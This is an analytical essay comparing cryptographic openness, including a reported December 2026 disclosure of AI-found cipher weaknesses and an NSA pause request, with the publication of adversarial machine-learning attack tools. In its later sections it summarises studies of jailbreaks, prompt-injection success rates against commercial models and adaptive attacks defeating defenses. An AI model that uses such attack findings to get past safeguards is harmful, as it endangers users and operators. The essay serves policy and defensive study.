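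NIST chose five finalists in 1999, and in October 2000 it selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA had reviewed the finalists and advised NIST that all five were secure enough for unclassified government data. In 2003 the government also approved AES, whose design was public, for classified information up to Top Secret.

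This is the best historical support for Draper's argument. The experts attacking each cipher wanted it to fail, and GARD's rule separating the testbed team from the defense teams served a similar purpose. But nobody yet depended on the AES candidates, so an attack on Magenta hurt only its designers' chances of winning. Companies and armies were already using image classifiers when DARPA published tools for attacking them.

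### How far the analogy holds

Machine learning researchers have adopted part of Kerckhoffs's principle. White-box tests rest on Shannon's assumption that the attacker knows the system, but a fully known classifier usually has no secret left to protect it the way a secret key protects a cipher of known design.

A model's parameters make a poor cryptographic key. There may be billions of them, and replacing them means retraining the model. Even then, an attack on the old model may transfer to the new one. Some defenses make secret random changes to each input, which are more like a key, but an attacker can often get around them by designing an input that works on average over many such changes.

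Cryptographic systems and machine learning systems also do different jobs. People who share a key can reject messages from anyone who doesn't have it, but a car's camera has to interpret whatever is in front of it, including a sign that an attacker has altered.

Security margins differ even more. AES with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. Cryptographers can also measure how close they have come to a better attack. This version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and by the end of the competition the best public attacks had reached seven. In 2011 researchers published an attack on all ten rounds that needed about 2¹²⁶ steps, which was only about four times faster than trying every key and posed no practical danger.

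A defense for a classifier can pass a demanding test with a far smaller security margin than a cipher would need. GARD's final target for images was to restore 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, a defense that meets the target raises it to 86%. The attack would still cause errors on about one in 22 images that the classifier would otherwise get right. An attacker who could choose among a few dozen images would probably find one that worked. Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken at a much lower rate of success.

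Randomized smoothing provides something like a margin for some inputs, but attackers may make a larger change than it covers, or a different kind of change. Draper acknowledged that his field had no measure comparable to key length. DARPA also described the existing methods for testing defenses as few and lacking in rigor, so a defense could go unbroken for years because nobody had attacked it properly.

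### The limits of cryptographers' measurements

Cryptographers can measure a cipher's security margin only against attacks they know about. In August 1977 *Scientific American* challenged readers to break a message encrypted with RSA, an early public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The magazine reported an estimate that factoring the 129-digit number in the key would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, using better methods and about eight months of work. RSA users have since moved to much longer keys.

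Some designs fail completely. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's later competition for post-quantum cryptography, ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers had publicly examined it for years before two researchers in Belgium broke one version in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. The competition worked as intended, because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, but years of withstanding attacks had not proved the cipher secure.

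Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that public-key encryption depends on uncertain mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. If so, public-key ciphers and machine learning defenses have more in common than Draper's comparison of their measurements implies. Cryptographers still have an advantage because they can often replace a failed cipher, as they did with DES. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, before the weaknesses were announced in December 2026.

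### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some ciphers in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a separate, more alarming release, the NSA told the operators of networks for classified and military information to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. It wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

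Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which ciphers were affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said in comments reproduced by Tsai that he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem involved anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two main families of public-key ciphers, and AES belongs to neither.

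NIST, which had run the AES competition in public, disclosed very little. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the agency's only statement by December 4 named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian, a security and privacy expert, thought the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been more informative. He also understood that the people who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

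In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some ciphers while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exact dates. They added that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

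### The request to pause research

*The New York Times* had reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. In their statement two days later, the companies mentioned neither a request nor a pause.

Later reports suggest that the research had in fact stopped. A December 6 Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such work at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had almost stopped in November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported the administration's request for a pause, but was unsure whether every company had complied. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption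 but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules, Geo News reported. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on ciphers, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. The agency had shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

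The "first look" resembles the review that academics accepted in 1981, but authors then could ignore the NSA's advice. A clearance requirement would control who could do the research. It would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government failed to keep controls on the use and export of strong encryption.

The government's legal powers may be limited, which would help explain why it asked for a pause instead of ordering one. NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research, so it neither protects the companies' own research nor gives the NSA power over it. A company that found a mathematical weakness with its own money and model could also argue that the government had no claim to the information and so could not classify it. Even so, one of Reuters's sources said some foreign cryptographers' work might be classified in a way that barred them from reading it.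 Davida faced a similar problem in 1978, when a secrecy order kept him from discussing his own invention.

### Arguments for and against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, accepted in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose threats to ciphers in use carefully, especially when defenders need time. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because modern cryptography owes much of its strength to open scrutiny, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence in the field, but her view of research restrictions fits a long tradition among academic cryptographers.

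Anthropic and OpenAI cited Draper and wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Draper had used this argument to defend releasing attacks to the public, but the two companies used it to defend looking for attacks and keeping the ones they found secret.

The officials' best reason for also slowing the research is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some in the intelligence agencies feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it against American encryption. A pause would leave less to steal, whereas careful disclosure does not stop a thief from taking unpublished results.

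A pause is less useful if rivals can make the same discoveries. Researchers at two American companies had separately found weaknesses within months, although the companies did not reveal whether these were the same ones. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math." This is a strong objection to permanent secrecy, but a short delay could protect users while they replace their ciphers. One of Reuters's sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish replacing their own ciphers in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. If the 90-day estimate is right, rivals might reach the same results before most users have replaced their ciphers.

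In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how to conduct it and who could see the results.

### What officials kept secret

Only days earlier, on November 30, Anthropic had openly published another attack, in AI-assisted research on lattice-based ciphers, a leading type of post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser explained that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten the systems in use. Anthropic thus published an attack that nobody could carry out, on ciphers that users were moving to, but withheld findings about ciphers they still relied on. The decisions seem to have depended more on how soon an attack could do harm than on its subject. But it is not public whether the NSA had any say in the lattice release,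 so the contrast is better evidence of Anthropic's judgment than of the government's.

The government's handling of the 2026 attack resembles what happened with DES. In the 1970s the NSA and IBM strengthened that cipher without revealing the attack that made this necessary, and in 2026 the NSA urged people to change ciphers without revealing what was wrong with the old ones. Both attacks were unknown to the public and threatened ciphers in use or about to come into use.

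People then had to trust the remedy without being able to check the reason for it, and the suspicions about DES lasted for years. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), mixed messages from officials and companies in 2026 left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. The companies and the White House tried to calm people with coordinated statements on December 5.

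Officials could not follow this approach for many attacks on machine learning, because they have no replacement to recommend. DARPA's GARD program used only published attacks, so it shows little about what the government would do with a new attack on widely used AI systems.

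## Whether open release helped defenders more than attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their 2026 findings about ciphers secret because few people knew them. DARPA revealed no secret attacks when it released GARD's tools, because the program used only published ones. The argument for restricting the tools therefore depends on how much work a finished library saves an attacker and what defenders would lose without it.

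### The case for restriction

GARD's testbed saves attackers the work of turning papers into working code, which many of them could not do themselves. FedScoop's *DARPA releases toolbox to test AI against attacks* reported that DARPA intended the tools to help keep foreign powers away from data and code that might be used in weapons. It also reported that any researcher could use the tools, which includes researchers working for those powers.

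The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives some idea of how much time a known attack can save. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known way around one AI system's restrictions on dangerous biology. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours to devise a new method, and the institute expected a novice to take far longer. But the newer system had stronger safeguards, so publication does not explain the whole difference. The result also gives some support to the view that publication helps defenders, because known methods apparently no longer worked on the newer system, and its developer could hardly have blocked them without knowing about them.

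Restricting release makes more sense if defenders cannot act on a warning. CSET's *Hacking AI* describes attack code as already widespread and defensive techniques as limited and lagging behind attacks. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls the basic weakness of machine learning "impossible to address completely." If so, a published attack could stay useful to an enemy for years, and American military systems would be among the targets.

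Secrecy might also keep an attack useful against rivals, because publishing it warns them to prepare. CSET's *Pentagon, Rivals to Play Cat and Mouse Game With AI* describes a possible contest in which the United States and its adversaries protect their own AI while developing ways to attack each other's. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation says this contest may be "the most consequential AI competition of all". The argument for secrecy fits SABER, whose contractors develop new attacks, much better than GARD, whose attacks were already public.

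Even if all these accounts of the danger are right, it does not follow that DARPA should have withheld its tools. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, came closer to that conclusion. They tentatively argued that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, for example to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, rather than people who attack it. They thought such misuse was hard to stop because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice. That reason does not apply to attacks on classifiers, which exploit the classifiers themselves, although these attacks often lack an easy fix as well.

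*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how commercial language models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, applies a similar argument to attacks on AI. Although the general strategies that worked were already public, the paper leaves out the exact prompts because they could give attackers "operational uplift". Researchers must request them from the author. Under the same policy, GARD would have supplied the attack code only on request.

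### What secrecy would cost defenders

Defenders also need working code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software and found that 36% came without usable code. Anyone who wants to test a product against an attack from one of those papers has to rebuild the attack first. Lent and colleagues argue that this delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because security staff are busy with alerts and incidents while an attacker can concentrate on one weakness. A shared library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) saves defenders the rebuilding.

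None of the 80 papers reported warning the affected company before publication. Many of the researchers attacked old models or ones they had trained themselves, so there may have been nobody to warn. But if private warnings are this rare, developers have to learn about most attacks from what researchers publish.

Lent and colleagues also cite a finding that attackers exploited more than half of a group of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. They use it to show how far behind defenders are, but it could equally support delaying publication until defenders are ready.

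*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) defends publishing a new attack and its test code, arguing that secrecy would leave developers unaware of a threat that determined adversaries could discover for themselves. This argument is persuasive when the adversary is a foreign intelligence service, but much less so when it is a petty criminal, who would probably never have discovered the attack. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) sets out the argument for transparency but concedes that hiding how a system works can help protect it.

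### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so a release could fail their test and still be worthwhile.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. It also helps them less if they cannot use the knowledge, perhaps because they do not read research or would still need scarce skills and equipment. The people who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing code extends this zone to people with less skill.

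What defenders gain likewise depends on what they already know and can use, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks and send the repair to its customers automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. To fix the problem completely, building owners would have had to replace their locks one by one.

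Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often used to defend GARD, that a release adds little to what is already public. If every researcher reasons this way, many small additions can together give attackers a great deal, so they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. As a major funder, DARPA was in a better position than any single laboratory to influence such a rule, but no rule adopted in 2019 could have recalled the attacks already online. The right measure of what GARD's release did is therefore how much it added to what attackers already had. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is more useful for deciding whether agencies should fund new attacks.

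### Publishing a taxonomy

Capable attackers learn little from a taxonomy like NIST's because they can read the papers it cites. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and image models, justifies its own publication by arguing that a clear overview of public work helps defenders and policymakers more than it helps adversaries who would read several dozen papers anyway. That argument does not cover adversaries who would not read the papers. A taxonomy could bring some of these people closer to being able to carry out an attack, but for most attacks they would still need code and access to a suitable target.

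Defenders gain more than attackers from a published taxonomy, because many defenders do not know that the attacks exist and can act on a warning even without a full fix. A warning also costs almost nothing to distribute. Under the framework, publishing a taxonomy is therefore the better choice, though the effect on both sides is probably small. The main exception is an attack that consists only of a short piece of text.

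### Publishing a testbed

Attackers could get working code well before DARPA's GARD program released its tools in 2021. In May 2017, the federal technology magazine FCW (2017) reported that the researcher Nicolas Papernot advised government agencies to start testing their models with CleverHans, a public attack library. IBM put its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) online a year later. GARD's release mainly added convenience, which matters most to people with limited skill.

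A library also gives an unskilled attacker only limited help. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, concluded that breaking a defended model requires an attack designed for that defense, and that this work could not be automated. Ready-made attacks are therefore most dangerous to models with weak defenses or none. AI agents have since made part of this conclusion outdated. By 2025, the best combination of agents could break 37% of the real defenses in the AutoAdvExBench test. Agents that can turn a paper into working code also make a library less useful to both attackers and defenders.

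Developers have an advantage over outsiders when they use a testbed, because many of the strongest attacks need full knowledge of the model, which outsiders usually lack. The patches in MITRE's APRICOT photographs, for instance, generally did worse against detectors they were not made for. Developers of open-weight models do not have this advantage, because anyone can download the model and attack it with full knowledge.

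Whether defenders gain more than attackers overall depends on what they do with the test results. They can retrain a model, limit its use or decide not to buy it, but each organization has to do this separately, and retraining usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A testbed favors defense if many developers run the tests, but mainly saves attackers work if few do.

### Publishing a new attack

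Publishing a new attack can greatly help attackers who have not discovered it themselves. A single discovery can also work against many models, as the Gray Swan competition on prompt injection showed. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Publishing one attack of this kind could endanger several companies' customers at once.

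Other people might find such attacks anyway. Contestants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so they did not seem to be running out of attacks. But a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and all 63 of the near-identical attacks came from one person. Publishing them would have given everyone a method that only one of the 464 contestants had found.

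The framework favors telling developers about a new attack before publishing the details, because a private warning lets a company protect a model that it runs on its own computers. A warning does much less for an open-weight model. The case for publishing the details becomes stronger once a fix is in place, or if others are likely to find the attack soon.

### Who uses the released tools

ART has 1.9 million recorded downloads, but the count does not distinguish a carmaker from a student, or an American company from a foreign intelligence service. The best-documented government user is the Pentagon's testing program, for which Two Six and IBM built versions of the tools. Researchers use them as well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, cites ART as a source of basic attacks and defenses and calls NIST's 2025 taxonomy "authoritative". Such citations show that researchers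 know the tools, but they are not evidence that any product became safer.

Misuse is harder to trace, because an altered image does not show which program produced it and the owner of the deceived system may never notice the attack. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had misused the tools.

The available evidence on attacks in general suggests that criminals have had little need for a research library. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, an undated paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Wendt found little evidence of open attacks using most of the known weaknesses but expected them to become common soon. The phishing pages in NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's rating for attackers' use of published research also suggest that criminals have had little need for such a library. This evidence is of little use for judging foreign armed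 forces, which might save a working attack for a war and would have no reason to reveal it.

### Defenses for image classifiers

In February 2020, almost two years before DARPA announced its release, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they examined. The defenses came from leading conferences, and the attacks used only well-known techniques. In 2017 almost no researchers tested a new defense against attacks designed to beat it, and by 2020 nearly all did, but their attacks were too weak. The main obstacle was therefore a lack of skill in using known techniques, which a better library only partly solves.

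Standard automated tests caught many weak defenses. *Auto-ART* describes a study that ran four standard attacks on more than 50 defended models and found that the original researchers had often overstated their models' accuracy under attack, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits tougher testing with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that attract attention, and with showing how hard it is to build a defense that works generally.

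The four standard attacks became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard separate from DARPA's Armory. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the classifier that did best under attack on each of three public image collections. The two CIFAR collections contain small photographs, and ImageNet contains larger and more varied ones. The attacker could change each color value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8 for CIFAR and 4 for ImageNet.

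| Image collection | Best ordinary classifier, normal images | Most robust classifier, normal images | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The average accuracy of defended ImageNet classifiers on normal images rose from 62.6% among models published in 2019 to 77.4% among those published in 2024. Over the same period, their gap with the best ordinary classifier narrowed from 25 percentage points to less than 14.

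DARPA published no official scores for GARD's defenses, but Bunzel's figures allow a rough comparison with DARPA's final target for images, which was to restore 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. If an attack reduced the best ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero, the most robust classifier would restore about 76% of the loss on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. DARPA's own scores could be quite different because it planned to use a wider range of attacks and to compare each defense with the same model undefended. Better defenses may also exist outside the leaderboard, whose newest model dates from 2024.

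These scores cover only small changes spread over an image, not patches or other kinds of alteration. *Auto-ART* cites a test of 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing under the worst combination of attacks.

### Defenses for language models

Researchers who turned to language models repeated many of the earlier mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defenses, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of older attacks to above 95% with the new ones.

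Nasr and colleagues wrote that testing of language model defenses was worse than testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier. Open tools and papers were evidently not enough to make researchers test properly, but open attack research did expose the failures.

In 2026, commercial models' resistance to prompt injection varies greatly with the setting. In Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once within 200 attempts with safeguards on, and 78.6% without them. A company that reads only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of an assistant that uses a web browser.

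Models also show signs of improving between versions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Up to 369 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on the older model, but that is too few to explain the difference. The researchers did not determine whether Google had learned from public attacks, run private tests or trained the newer model differently.

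Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Repeated rounds could eventually show whether agents are becoming harder to hijack, but Gray Swan plans to design new scenarios each time, which makes the rounds difficult to compare.

### A world without the release

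These studies all measure how often attacks succeed or how accurate defended models are, so any link to DARPA's decision is an inference. Measuring the decision's effect would require knowing what attackers and defenders would have done if DARPA had kept the tools to itself. CleverHans and IBM's toolbox would still have been public, and Tramèr's and Nasr's teams could probably have done the same research. Armory depended most on DARPA, and its successor has few recorded downloads. The release therefore probably made little difference to either side.

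Comparing the years before and after the release does not show which side it helped more, because models, training methods and attackers' targets all changed over the same period. Defenders' and attackers' successes can also go unseen. A developer who finds a weakness and fixes it before selling a product leaves no incident to count, and an army that can defeat a rival's drone will try to keep the method secret.

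Researchers could answer part of the question by giving some teams the published papers and others the papers plus the testbed. All teams could use AI coding agents, and the researchers would time how long each took to break a model and then to strengthen it. The AI Security Institute has made a similar comparison in biology. Non-experts who used leading AI models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one as those who used only the internet.

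Such an experiment would show how much a testbed helps novices and ordinary developers. It would reveal much less about a foreign army, because outsiders cannot observe its experts or private software. DARPA's baseline exercises in SABER should come closer to measuring the danger from such an army.
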